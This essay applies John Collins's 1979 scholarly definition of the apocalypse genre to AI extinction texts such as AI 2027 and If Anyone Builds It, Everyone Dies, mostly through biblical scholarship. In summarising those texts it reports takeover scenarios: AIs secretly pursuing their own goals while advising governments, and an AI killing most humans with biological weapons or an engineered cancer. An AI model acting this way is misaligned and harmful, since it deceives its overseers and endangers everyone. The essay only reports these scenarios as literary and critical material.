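# Is AI extinction writing apocalyptic? Scholarly definitions of the apocalypse genre applied to AI risk books and essays

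## What "apocalypse" means to scholars, and which AI texts are tested here

In biblical scholarship, an apocalypse is a type of story in which a being from another world reveals a supernatural reality and a future salvation to a human. In everyday English, the word means a catastrophe, usually the end of the world, and requires no revelation. Journalists and critics now often use the everyday sense to describe AI extinction writing, meaning texts whose main claim is that advanced artificial intelligence could kill all or nearly all humans. A typical example is The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026), in which the columnist Brian Phillips runs a mock tournament of AI doomsday scenarios.

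A text can fit one sense of "apocalypse" without fitting the other. An author can describe the death of every human being without writing an apocalypse in the scholars' sense, and some ancient apocalypses deal only with the fate of individual souls, not the end of the world. So a critic who calls a book about AI "apocalyptic" may be commenting on its subject, its literary form or the beliefs of the people behind it, and evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the others.

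### From a Greek word to a genre

The Greek noun *apokalypsis* means "revelation" or "unveiling", according to Bible Odyssey, a website of the Society of Biblical Literature. It is the first word of the last book of the New Testament, known in English as Revelation or the Apocalypse of John. Collins (1979), in *Apocalypse*, a volume of the journal *Semeia*, traces the narrower use of the term to that opening verse, from which readers extended it to works that resembled John's. The popular meaning presumably also comes from Revelation, since most people remember the book's plagues and final battle rather than the unveiling.

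Ancient labels are little help in deciding what belongs to the genre. Few ancient works call themselves apocalypses, and Bible Odyssey dates the earliest of these to the second century CE. Manuscript titles can also mislead. The *Apocalypse of Moses* is a version of the *Life of Adam and Eve* and has little in common with most apocalypses. Several works that clearly belong to the genre have other titles. Collins concludes that an apocalypse is "simply that which scholars can agree to call an 'apocalypse'", and in his volume he tried to get them to agree on something consistent.

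If scholars built the category of apocalypse by looking for recurring features, anyone can look for the same features in modern texts. Collins leaves open that people produced writings of this type independently in other traditions, "in ancient or in modern times". He also insists that similarity between two texts does not imply that one descends from the other. Finding a feature of the book of Daniel in an essay about AI would therefore not show that the essayist had borrowed from Daniel, or had ever read it.

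Bible Odyssey warns that no ancient author knew the modern definition of an apocalypse, that forcing texts to fit it can create problems, and that looking for shared features tends to hide what is distinctive in each work. These risks are greater with a social media thread than with books written within a few centuries of each other around the Mediterranean.

### Genre, eschatology and ideology

For much of the twentieth century, scholars used "apocalyptic" as a noun for a loose complex of writings and ideas. The German Old Testament scholar Gerhard von Rad denied that these writings formed a distinct genre and saw them as a *mixtum compositum*, a mixture of smaller forms. Collins replies that apocalypses do contain visions, prayers and exhortations, but the larger frame that holds them together can have recurring features of its own. He also objects that von Rad used "apocalyptic" unclearly,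 without separating its literary, sociological and theological senses.

Paul Hanson and Michael Stone each separated the strands in 1976, Hanson in a dictionary article on apocalypticism and Stone in an essay on the lists of revealed things in this literature. *Apocalypse Now* (Yarbro Collins, 2011) cites both near the start of its history of the field. Collins adopted their distinction, which runs as follows.

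- **Apocalypse** is a literary genre. Only a text, or a self-contained part of one, can be an apocalypse.
- **Apocalyptic eschatology** is a religious outlook. Eschatology is the set of beliefs someone holds about the final events of history or of a person's life, and the apocalyptic variety is the one found in apocalypses.
- **Apocalypticism** is the ideology of a group or movement that lives by such an outlook.

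When people call a modern text apocalyptic, they most often mean its outlook. In the usual pattern, according to PaleoJudaica's *Reynolds on Jewish Apocalyptic and NT* (2017), history runs in stages, the present is the next-to-last, and the last often brings judgment for the wicked and vindication for the righteous. Hanson defined this outlook by contrast with the eschatology of the Hebrew prophets. According to DiTommaso's *Apocalypses and Apocalypticism in Antiquity Part II*, Hanson held that the prophets expected God to carry out his plan within the history of their nation and the world. In apocalyptic eschatology, as *The Apocalyptic Genre and Biblical Interpretation* summarizes Hanson, salvation lies in a future beyond ordinary history, and God has to intervene directly to bring it about.

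Hanson also theorized that this way of thinking arose among prophetic groups that lost out to the temple authorities after the Jews returned from exile in Babylon. Stephen Cook disagrees, arguing that it arose among priests. Their dispute is about apocalypticism, the social phenomenon, and doesn't affect which books are apocalypses. Collins makes the general point that one movement can use several genres, and authors from quite different settings can use the same genre.

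A text can therefore contain apocalyptic eschatology without being an apocalypse, and Paul's letters are the clearest example. The New Testament scholar Ernst Käsemann called apocalyptic the mother of Christian theology. First Things' *Apocalypse and Eschatology* explains that he meant the first Christians expected Jesus to return soon, and that this expectation shaped everything else they thought. Käsemann thought no perspective could be more apocalyptic than that of Paul, who believed that the world's subjection to God had begun but was not complete. Yet Paul set out this view in his own voice, in letters to congregations whose quarrels he was trying to settle. In 2 Corinthians he mentions that someone, evidently himself, was once caught up into the third heaven, but he declines to repeat what he heard there, which would have been the content of an apocalypse.

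Collins wants to reserve "apocalyptic eschatology" for the eschatology that appears in apocalypses or that a reader can recognise by analogy with them. On that usage, scholars have to decide which texts are apocalypses before they can identify the eschatology. Some scholars use "apocalyptic" more loosely, as do journalists who apply it to anything about the end. Reynolds (2024), in *The necessity of form and spatial content for defining "apocalypse" and "apocalyptic"*, complains that his colleagues put eschatology ahead of everything else and so apply the word to texts that lack the form of a revelation or any account of another world.

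### Four ancient books

Scholars disagree about exactly which works are apocalypses, but Collins names five that belong on any list: Daniel 7–12, 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch and Revelation. Four of them are enough to illustrate the genre.

**Daniel 7–12** is the second half of the Book of Daniel in the Hebrew Bible. Daniel, a Jewish exile at the courts of Babylon and Persia in the sixth century BCE, sees visions of beasts and warring kingdoms, which angels explain to him. The book took its final form much later, in 167–164 BCE, when the Seleucid king Antiochus IV Epiphanes suppressed Jewish worship and the Maccabees led a revolt.

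**1 Enoch** is a collection of Jewish writings from several centuries, all attributed to Enoch, a patriarch from before the Flood whom God "took", according to Genesis. In its best-known parts, angels guide Enoch through heaven and to the ends of the earth, where he sees the storehouses of the winds and the places where the dead await judgment. Other parts survey the whole of history.

**4 Ezra** is a Jewish response to the Roman destruction of the Jerusalem temple in 70 CE. It is set after the earlier, Babylonian destruction and narrated by the scribe Ezra. Ezra protests that God has treated Israel unjustly, the angel Uriel argues with him, and then Ezra sees a series of visions.

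**Revelation** is by a Christian named John, who addressed it from the island of Patmos to seven churches in what is now western Turkey. Unlike the other three authors, he appears to have written under his own name. Christ and angels show him God's throne room, a series of disasters, the fall of a city he calls Babylon, and finally a new heaven and a new earth.

### The AI extinction argument

The modern texts make much the same argument. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction by staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, gives a compact version. It notes that leading AI companies say they want to build systems that can do anything a human can do, and argues that nothing makes progress stop at the human level. In the board game Go, for example, programs went within about a year from never beating a professional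 to never losing to the best ones. The likely result is superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. Such a system would very probably pursue goals, and with present methods its developers would very probably fail to give it the goals they intended. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, since humans would stand in its way and could not win a conflict with it. *The Problem* concludes that extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding, and that governments could still prevent this with a sufficiently aggressive response. Others who take the danger seriously are less certain. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has put the chance of extinction within twenty years at 10%, and on another occasion rated the existential threat above 50%. Many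 researchers reject one or more steps of the argument, but its soundness does not affect the genre of the texts that make it.

### Five texts with one claim

The five texts tested here all claim that AI could kill everyone, but they have little else in common. They are a story with dated events, a book-length argument, a numbered list, a single sentence and a thread of posts. All five would qualify as apocalypses if the shared claim were enough, but some may come closer than others if form also counts. Their forecasts are part of the material under study, not a guide to what AI can do in late 2026.

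*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published online in April 2025, is the most fully narrative of the five texts. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who has written forecasts of this kind since 2021. He and three co-authors supplied the content, and Alexander, a blogger, rewrote it to make it more engaging. The story begins in mid-2025 and advances a few months at a time, later month by month. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which is racing a Chinese rival, DeepCent, to build more capable AI. After October 2027 the story splits into a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. In the "race" ending, an AI called Consensus-1 kills most humans with biological weapons in mid-2030 because they impede its factories. Drones hunt down the survivors, and robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study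 or revival".

Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people for *AI 2027*. They say they aimed for predictive accuracy and are not recommending the scenario. They also say its pace is close to the one they consider single most likely, though their median dates for human-level AI are somewhat later. Of the texts tested here, *AI 2027* fits the label "AI extinction writing" most loosely, because extinction happens in only one of its endings. It opens with a broader prediction, that superhuman AI will change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did.

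Little, Brown and Company published Yudkowsky and Soares's 272-page book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* on 16 September 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about superintelligence for some two decades. Nate Soares is MIRI's president. Most of the book is argument for a general reader. It also includes one story of how extinction might unfold, which Yudkowsky and Soares present as one possibility among others, and an account of what humanity would have to do to survive. They make a conditional claim, that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI.

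Yudkowsky had made much the same case to a smaller audience in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which he posted in June 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a human at all kinds of tasks. The post is a list of more than forty numbered points, with no plot or characters. Its main claim is that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would kill everyone if researchers continued on their course at the time. One central reason is that researchers would have to get the AGI's goals right on the first critical try, with no chance to learn from a fatal mistake.

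The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence statement in May 2023, and hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton, signed it. The signatories ask the world to make "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement includes no mechanism, date or probability, which is presumably part of why so many people signed it.

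The most recent text is a set of posts on the social platform X in which Jacob Coxon, aged 27, explained why he left the AI company Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and according to The Ringer he had spent four months at Anthropic after three years at OpenAI. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) counts seven posts and treats them as the latest example of an established form, the public resignation over safety, after Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in 2024 and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026.

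The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi printed all seven posts. Coxon accuses both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and predicts systems that can "hack anything" and acquire real power. In the third post, he reports other people's fears of extinction. He says those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that senior figures who choose sensible phrases for the press admit their fear in private. He never describes how AI would kill everyone. The later posts discuss why the companies carry on, the chances of an agreement between them, and a possible temporary ban on making models more capable. In the last one, he urges researchers at the AI companies to consider calling "for different conditions" instead of keeping their heads down.

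## The 1979 definition: how it was built and what it requires

Before the late 1970s, most scholars who wrote about apocalypses studied a few famous ones in detail and generalized from them. Collins doubted these generalizations because nobody had checked them against the whole literature. Lists of typical features also left much to the reader's judgment. *Revelation as an apocalypse* (Van Niekerk and Van Eck, 2025) summarizes one such list, which the German scholar Klaus Koch gave in a 1972 book. Koch named six literary features, including false authorship and symbolic imagery, and eight "moods and ideas", including the expectation that the present order will soon end. All of these also occur in other kinds of writing, so for Koch an apocalypse differed only in how it combined them.

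Collins and his colleagues in the Society of Biblical Literature's Genres Project looked instead for a core that all apocalypses share. The definition they published in *Semeia* 14 is now widely accepted, according to Van Niekerk and Van Eck.

### How the group chose its features

Scholars at the time used "apocalyptic" in ways that were hard to reconcile. Some applied it to any writing that claims to reveal something, whatever the content. Others reserved it for a small group of mostly Jewish works that present past history as prophecy and expect the transformation of the cosmos. Collins rejected the broad use because it erased the difference between apocalypses and other revelations. He also rejected the narrow use, which left out many books that scholars normally called apocalyptic and ignored everything in the remaining books that didn't concern history or the end of the world.

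The group therefore began with every text that anyone, ancient or modern, had called an apocalypse or apocalyptic, and added any others that looked similar. They limited the survey to the eastern Mediterranean between about 250 BCE and 250 CE, with some exceptions for works of uncertain date. Collins took the Jewish and Persian texts and Adela Yarbro Collins the early Christian ones. Francis Fallon took the Gnostic texts, whose authors expected salvation through secret knowledge. Harold Attridge covered Greek and Latin literature, and Anthony Saldarini covered the later rabbinic writings.

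They then listed the recurring features and charted which texts had them, using an asterisk for any feature that was uncertain, implied or very minor. The few features found in every accepted work became the definition. Fifteen Jewish and twenty-four early Christian texts met it, along with a substantial group of Gnostic ones and a few from elsewhere. Part of a longer work could qualify if it made sense on its own, so 1 Enoch contains five separate apocalypses, and chapters 2–5 of the *Testament of Levi* are an apocalypse inside a work of another kind.

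This procedure is somewhat circular. If a text lacked one of the core features, the group classified it as something else, so it could not count as evidence against the core. Collins conceded that some cases would always be disputable and based his argument on the many works that fit. Van Niekerk and Van Eck note that researchers now seldom define genres by lists of traits.

Collins's survey was also incomplete because scholars had not yet published all of the Dead Sea Scrolls, the Jewish manuscripts from caves near Qumran. He found only a few fragments among them that might be apocalypses. In *Reimagining Apocalypticism*, DiTommaso and Goff (2023) write with the full collection available, and one of their opening questions is whether the genre is still useful for studying this literature.

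The definition leaves out purpose and social setting. Collins thought both mattered for understanding a text, but for most ancient works scholars can only guess at them. Omitting them was the most controversial decision in the volume, and in 1986 other scholars proposed adding a statement of purpose.

### The thirteen headings

The group arranged its recurring features under thirteen headings, which it called the master-paradigm. No apocalypse has all of them.

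Headings 1 to 3 cover the manner of revelation. The human recipient, or seer, may see a vision, hear a speech, talk with the revealer, travel through heaven or hell, or read a heavenly book. Texts usually combine these, with speech explaining what the seer has seen. The otherworldly mediator, the supernatural being who delivers or explains the revelation, is most often an angel, but in some Christian texts it is Christ. The seer is usually a revered figure from the distant past. The group also recorded the seer's state of mind before the revelation and his reaction to it, typically awe or confusion.

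Headings 4 to 9 place events in time. Some apocalypses go back to the creation or to Adam's sin. Some review later history, either openly as the past or as *ex eventu* prophecy, in which the author presents past events as predictions. Gnostic texts add a salvation that believers already have through knowledge. The end comes next and may begin with persecution or with upheavals in nature and society. Judgment follows and can fall on sinners, the physical world or evil powers. Salvation may mean a renewed world, the resurrection of the dead or some other life after death. Collins specifies that both judgment and salvation come about by supernatural means.

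Heading 10 covers the other world's regions and inhabitants, good or evil. The remaining three headings cover what the mediator tells the seer to do and how the story ends. The mediator may urge the seer to behave in a certain way, though this is rare outside a few Christian works. Collins kept this exhortation on the list because he thought all apocalypses try to influence how their readers live, even when nobody in the story gives explicit advice. After the revelation, the mediator may tell the seer to publish it or keep it secret. Finally, the seer may wake up or return to earth, and the mediator may depart.

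Many of these features are typical of apocalypses but not necessary to them. The most disputed is pseudonymity, or writing under a false name. All the Jewish and Gnostic apocalypses in the survey are pseudonymous, as are most of the Christian ones. The exceptions include Revelation and the *Shepherd of Hermas*, a second-century Christian work. In 1968 the scholar Bruce Jones argued that Revelation could not be an apocalypse because John wrote under his own name. In her chapter of Collins's volume, Yarbro Collins replied that Jewish authors of the period also used false names in other genres, as in the *Wisdom of Solomon*. Pseudonymity is thus not universal among apocalypses or unique to them, and it would be odd for a definition to exclude Revelation, the book that gave the genre its name.

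Other familiar features fail the same test. Jubilees 23, a chapter in a Jewish retelling of Genesis, has no vision, only a speech by an angel. Most apocalypses have no review of history.

### The six elements of the definition

After removing everything optional, Collins put what was left into one long sentence. It contains six requirements.

1. **Revelation.** An apocalypse is "revelatory literature", which means that someone discloses what was hidden.
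2. **Narrative framework.** The text tells the story of how the disclosure happened. The revealed information alone is not enough.
3. **Otherworldly mediator.** A being from another world delivers, explains or guides the revelation.
4. **Human recipient.** A human being receives it. Collins adds that an apocalypse is never simply a direct pronouncement, whether the speaker is heavenly or human.
5. **Future salvation.** The reality disclosed is temporal, "insofar as it envisages eschatological salvation". Collins describes this final salvation as definitive.
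6. **Another world.** The reality is also spatial, because it includes "another, supernatural world". This world already exists, and angels or demons are active in it.

The first four elements concern form and the last two content. The definition does not require the author to believe in the revelation, so an invented one counts if it has all six elements within the story. Several of the Greek and Latin apocalypses are passages in philosophical works or poems, where the author used the form to make an argument or for literary effect. One is the myth of Er at the end of Plato's *Republic*, in which a soldier comes back from the dead and describes how souls are judged. Another is the hero's journey to the underworld in Book 6 of Virgil's *Aeneid*.

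### Transcendence and the afterlife

Collins argues that the shared features belong together and are not a list of coincidences. He calls transcendence the key word of the definition, by which he means that both the knowledge in an apocalypse and the salvation it promises come from beyond the human world.

Collins's argument starts with the mediator. If an angel has to bring the knowledge, humans could not have found it, and there must be another world where more is known than in ours, even about human affairs. The angels, demons and heavenly places in the text confirm that the other world exists and show that it shapes life on earth. The promised salvation then takes people out of the ordinary human condition. Whether they rise to heaven or live on a renewed earth, their existence is radically different and no longer limited by death. Both the knowledge and the rescue therefore come from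 the other world. In his reading, the underlying problem in all the Jewish apocalypses is that "this world is out of joint" and cannot supply its own remedy.

The argument gives a good reason to treat the six elements as a unit, but it is less reliable as an account of what authors felt. Collins himself warns that a heavenly journey in Plato or Cicero need not express the same alienation as a nearly identical one in a Jewish or Gnostic text.

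Transcendence also explains why personal afterlife matters so much. A nation that wins one war can lose the next, and people would still die even under a perfect government, so a salvation that leaves death in place is hard to call definitive. The survey supports this, since some form of life after death is the most constant part of the salvation that apocalypses promise. It is the only element of the final events that all twenty-four Christian apocalypses share. Thirteen of them offer no other hope for the future, and only three expect the cosmos to be both destroyed and renewed.

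Only two of the fifteen Jewish apocalypses do not mention an afterlife explicitly. One is the *Apocalypse of Weeks*, a short section of 1 Enoch that divides history into ten "weeks". In it, the godless perish and a new heaven replaces the old one. The text does not say that the righteous survive, though Collins thinks it surely implies this. The other is the apocalypse in the *Testament of Levi*, where angels in heaven minister to God on behalf of the righteous, who may be destined to join them. Both passages are now part of longer works that do refer to an afterlife.

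However, the definition does not include the word "afterlife". Collins mentions it in the explanation before the definition, as the mark of the salvation that apocalypses envisage. A text that promised humanity a permanent rescue without overcoming death would therefore fit the definition's wording better than the pattern Collins found.

### Six types of apocalypse

The group divided the genre into six types, based on whether the seer travels to another world and what kind of ending the revelation describes.

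| What the revelation covers | No otherworldly journey | Otherworldly journey |
|---|---|---|
| A review of history, a final crisis and a cosmic or political ending | Daniel 7–12, 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch | *Apocalypse of Abraham* |
| A cosmic or political ending, but no review of history | Revelation, *Shepherd of Hermas* | 1 Enoch 1–36, 2 Enoch |
| Only the fate of individuals | *Apocryphon of John* (Gnostic) | 3 Baruch, Plato's myth of Er |

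Collins calls the works in the top left cell "historical" apocalypses. Generalizations about apocalyptic literature often rest on them, but they are only six of the fifteen Jewish apocalypses and are extremely rare elsewhere. The one Christian example, *Jacob's Ladder*, is probably an adaptation of a Jewish work.

Collins considered whether the historical apocalypses and the heavenly journeys were two separate genres. One reason to separate them is that no apocalypse from before the Christian era combines a review of history with a journey. He treated them as one genre because both groups have the same core and some works fall between them. Revelation, for example, has neither a review of history nor a full journey, but it closely resembles Daniel. It is also very similar to the *Similitudes of Enoch*, a part of 1 Enoch in which Enoch travels through heaven and sees visions of judgment much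 like Daniel's.

### What the definition excludes

The group rejected many texts that share ideas, images or even a title with the apocalypses. Usually one missing element was enough.

**Oracles** have no mediator. A prophet speaks directly for God, or a prophetess such as the Sibyl speaks under divine inspiration. Isaiah 24–27, often called the Isaiah apocalypse, describes cosmic upheaval and the destruction of death. Collins finds apocalyptic eschatology in these chapters but still classifies them as prophetic oracles. In the fourth book of the *Sibylline Oracles*, fire destroys the world and the righteous rise from the dead, but no angel explains these events.

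**Testaments** are farewell speeches in which a father or leader near death advises his heirs and often predicts the future. The *Testament of Moses* has almost the full sequence of final events, from disguised history through persecution and judgment to the exaltation of Israel among the stars. But Moses, a human, tells Joshua about these events on his own authority, not that of an otherworldly being who brought him the message.

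**Revelatory dialogues** consist of questions and answers, often between Jesus and his disciples. They lack the required narrative framework because they don't describe how the revealer appeared or left. The *Apocalypse of Thomas* also lacks this framework, so it doesn't qualify despite its name. In it the exalted Christ tells Thomas about the last seven days of the world, but the text gives no time or place and doesn't describe Thomas's reaction. Yarbro Collins classifies it as an oracle.

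A vision's content can also keep it from qualifying as an apocalypse. In the first six chapters of Zechariah, an angel explains a series of visions that include much about the heavenly world, but the future change is limited to the land of Israel. Nobody overcomes death, and the cosmos stays as it is. In 1 Enoch 83–84, Enoch sees the destruction of the earth and prays that a righteous remnant may survive. The passage does not otherwise mention salvation, and it is unclear whether he has seen the final destruction or Noah's flood. Collins considers it too brief and obscure to be an apocalypse.

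Some texts were harder to classify. In chapter 13 of Mark's Gospel, Jesus tells four disciples about wars, persecution, the darkening of the sun and the gathering of the chosen. In her chapter of Collins's volume, Yarbro Collins excluded this passage for lacking an otherworldly mediator. She argued that Jesus, before his resurrection, is not an otherworldly being in the way that angels or the risen Christ are, but acknowledged that this depends on how one understands the Gospel's view of Jesus. In the *Apocalypse of Weeks*, Enoch recites the revelation himself and only reports that he learned it from angels, so the text retells an apocalypse more than it presents one. Collins still included it because it was similar enough to the other apocalypses.

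### Daniel 7, element by element

DiTommaso and Goff describe Daniel as the only apocalypse in the Hebrew Scriptures. Its seventh chapter is a convenient test case because it is short and contains nearly everything the 1979 definition requires.

The *narrative framework* begins in the opening verse. In the first year of King Belshazzar of Babylon, Daniel has a dream in bed and writes it down. At the end of the chapter he is pale and frightened, and keeps the matter to himself. The *revelation* comes in between. Four monstrous beasts climb out of the sea, the last with iron teeth and ten horns. An eleventh horn grows, with human eyes and a boastful mouth. A court then sits in heaven, and the fourth beast is killed and burned.

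Daniel is the *human recipient*. He does not understand what he has seen, so he asks one of the figures standing near the throne what it means. The figure, an angel, is the *otherworldly mediator*. He explains that the beasts are four kings or kingdoms, and that the last horn is a king who will oppress God's people for a limited time. In the story, Daniel's confusion gives the angel a reason to speak.

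The angel also promises *future salvation*. After the court takes away the king's power, the people of the holy ones of the Most High receive a kingdom that will last forever, and no human army brings this about. Chapter 7 does not mention life after death, but in chapter 12 many of the dead awake, some to everlasting life and others to disgrace, and the wise shine like stars. Ancient readers often identified the stars with angels, so the wise leaders apparently join the angels. Collins considers it legitimate to combine the chapters because the units of Daniel 7–12 describe the same events in different ways and form one composite work.

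The *other world* appears in the heavenly court scene. God, as the Ancient of Days, sits on a throne of flames with countless attendants before him. A figure "like a son of man" (one who looks human) arrives on the clouds and receives authority over all nations. Collins thinks this figure and the holy ones are most probably angels. The earthly conflict therefore has a counterpart in heaven, where the archangel Michael plays a decisive part in chapters 10–12.

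Daniel 7 also has several typical features that the definition does not require. Daniel is a pseudonym, the sequence of kingdoms is largely *ex eventu* prophecy, and the dream physically distresses the seer.

In chapter 2 of the same book, King Nebuchadnezzar dreams of a statue made of four metals, which stand for four kingdoms, and a stone smashes it. God will then establish a kingdom that nothing can destroy. The outline of history is much the same as in chapter 7, but here Daniel interprets the dream. He is a human wise man, not an otherworldly mediator, so Collins does not count the chapter as an apocalypse. It is also unclear whether the new kingdom changes the nature of the world, and there is no sign of a personal afterlife.

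### Three grades of match

The group's charts were not designed for modern secular texts. An asterisk could show that an angel was barely present or only implied, but not that something else had taken its place. Comparing such texts with the definition requires three grades.

- **Literal match:** the element is present as Collins defines it. The attendant who explains Daniel's dream is a literal match for the otherworldly mediator.
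- **Match by substitution:** the element is present only if something secular stands in for it. Suppose that, in a science fiction story, a visitor from another planet tells a farmer what will happen to the earth. The visitor comes from another world, but a natural one, and so can only substitute for the angel.
- **No match:** the element is absent and nothing stands in for it. The *Testament of Moses* has no match for the mediator, because Moses simply speaks to Joshua.

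The 1979 definition requires a literal match for all six elements, so a text that substitutes something else for even one of them is not an apocalypse in that sense. Substitutions are still worth recording, because a story with stand-ins for all six elements is much closer to Daniel than an essay with nothing corresponding to any of them.

Collins calls the genre a "heuristic device", a tool for finding things out as well as for sorting texts. It helps readers know which features to expect and notice where a work departs from the pattern. For example, 4 Ezra emphasizes that Ezra has never gone down to Hades or up to heaven, a detail that seems unremarkable unless the reader knows that many other seers made such journeys.

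## Who reveals the future, and to whom

The 1979 definition requires an apocalypse to include a story about how a human came to know what will happen. This story is the narrative frame, and its two characters are the mediator and the seer, so it makes sense to test the three elements together. In Daniel 7, Daniel dreams that four beasts climb out of the sea and the last king loses his power, and he questions an attendant by the throne. Without Daniel, his dream and his question, the chapter would still tell a story about the future, but it would no longer be an apocalypse, because nobody in it would learn anything from anyone.

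### Stories with no vision

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, looks like the best candidate because it has the most plot. The story begins in mid-2025 with the line "The world sees its first glimpse of AI agents". An unnamed narrator who takes no part in events tells it in the present tense. Nobody has a vision or travels to another world. The narrator sometimes adds explanations in separate boxes, including one on why the forecast becomes much less certain after 2026.

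The introduction is the closest thing the scenario has to a frame. In it, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote the first period, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They wrote the hopeful branch later, and it took several attempts. Like Daniel's opening verse, this account explains how the contents came to be written down. It can stand in for a frame, but only weakly, because Daniel writes down what he saw, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues made up a story and revised it.

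One situation inside the plot is closer to a revelation. Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, asked Kokotajlo why governments in the scenario keep giving the machines more freedom. Kokotajlo told him to imagine being the president while superintelligences present "wonderful forecasts" of how they could transform the economy within a year. Here a mind greater than any human's tells a human ruler what is coming, though whether a machine could count as an otherworldly being is a separate question. The reader does not learn the story through these briefings, and Kokotajlo and colleagues do not claim them as a source. The advisers may also be unreliable, because AIs in the scenario secretly pursue their own goals.

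Yudkowsky and Soares tell their extinction story in the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable, which, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, wipes out humanity with an engineered cancer. The narrator openly treats the story as invented, writing at one point "One can imagine that if Galvanic had even more thorough monitoring tools" before considering what the company might then have noticed. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say the scenario "isn't a prediction" and that a longer book would have explored several. *Book Review*, a long essay on LessWrong, points out that they often list several tactics Sable tries and add that it doesn't matter which one works. This differs from the Book of Daniel, where an angel explains a vision of beasts coming out of the sea and it matters which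 beasts they are.

The book also has parables, one at the start of every chapter, according to The Spectator. In the first, gods play a game with the species of the earth. These otherworldly beings speak only to each other, with no human listening, and Yudkowsky and Soares say outright that nothing like this ever happened. Elsewhere they imagine aliens who study early humans. As Quirk summarizes the point in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, the aliens would find it extremely hard to predict that people would one day prefer ice cream to every food their ancestors ate. An angel in an apocalypse knows the human future better than humans do, but Yudkowsky and Soares use these aliens to show how hard it is to foresee what a trained mind will want.

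The numbered points of "AGI Ruin" and the Center for AI Safety's single sentence contain no story of either kind.

### How the authors say they know

In Collins's account, an angel has to bring the revelation because it "does not fall within the compass of human knowledge". So it matters what basis the AI texts give for their claims.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they based their scenario on trend extrapolation, wargames, feedback from experts, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasts that succeeded. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extend straight lines on graphs of computing power, algorithmic improvement and test scores. In 2027 the AIs in the scenario begin to speed up AI research, which makes the lines much harder to extend. During that year the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at all tasks. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this progress could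 plausibly be about five times faster or slower.

Kokotajlo and colleagues call their forecasting "an impossible task" and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go. They still think it is worth trying, just as it is worth the US military's time to game out a conflict over Taiwan. When human knowledge runs out in an apocalypse, an angel reveals the rest, whereas these forecasters keep guessing and say that they are guessing.

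Yudkowsky and Soares are far more certain, but they don't claim any special access to the future either. In a passage that *Book Review* quotes, they deny being clever enough to predict things that are hard to predict. They say that humanity's fate after superintelligence can be "an easy call", given enough background knowledge and careful reasoning. Their examples, which Quirk quotes, are deliberately ordinary. Anyone can predict that a particular lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will come up, and that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without tracking the molecules. Quirk likes the distinction between easy and hard calls, but he finds the confidence of the physics comparison smug. He objects to how sure they are, not to where they got the idea.

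"AGI Ruin" makes the boldest claim about where its ideas came from. Yudkowsky writes that he figured the problem out "using the null string as input". In programming, a null string is empty text, so he means that nobody had to explain the danger to him. Seers such as Ezra and Daniel say the reverse, since their authority comes from what someone else told them.

The one-sentence statement gives no source at all. Readers have the claim and the list of people who signed it.

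Coxon does report being told that senior figures in AI companies are more afraid than they admit in public. Gizmodo quotes the line "I hear the same people express fear privately". He is passing on something hidden, which he heard in private from people who presumably know more than he does. In outline, this is closer to a revelation than anything in the much longer *AI 2027*.

The resemblance is limited because his informants are human. He was in a good position to learn that they are afraid, and he did, but he could not tell from their fear whether they were right.

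### The expert as seer

A defender of the apocalyptic reading could reply that no one expects angels in a secular book, and that the expert now takes the seer's role. This is the strongest argument for counting secular substitutes as a match, and it is fairly persuasive.

Most people can't examine an advanced AI system, and even the engineers who train one can't read its goals from what Yudkowsky and Soares call its "inscrutable numbers". A few people who have studied these systems for years see a pattern that others miss, and it upsets them enough to warn the public. Collins's group listed the seer's distress among the genre's recurring features. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Douthat introduced as "herald of the apocalypse", said that the subject still gives him nightmares. Kokotajlo traced the shock to 2020, when the language model GPT-3 convinced him that the change would probably come in his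 lifetime.

Some critics also think that readers rely on the person more than the reasoning. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the people who expect AI to kill everyone have "a central figure", Yudkowsky, instead of a central argument. It says that he and Soares offer vague theory and parables where a reader would expect evidence. If that is right, their book works somewhat like an ancient apocalypse, whose readers had to accept what Enoch or Ezra reported because they could not check it themselves.

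But the roles are hard to assign. If the expert is the seer, the only candidates for mediator are graphs, wargames and colleagues. If the expert is the mediator and the public is the seer, then the mediator is human, which is why Collins excluded the *Testament of Moses* from the genre.

The more serious problem is that readers can check an argument. In 4 Ezra, by contrast, when Ezra questions what Uriel tells him, Uriel asks him to weigh fire, measure the wind and call back a day that has passed. Ezra can't do any of this, and the lesson is that a human can't judge what the angel knows.

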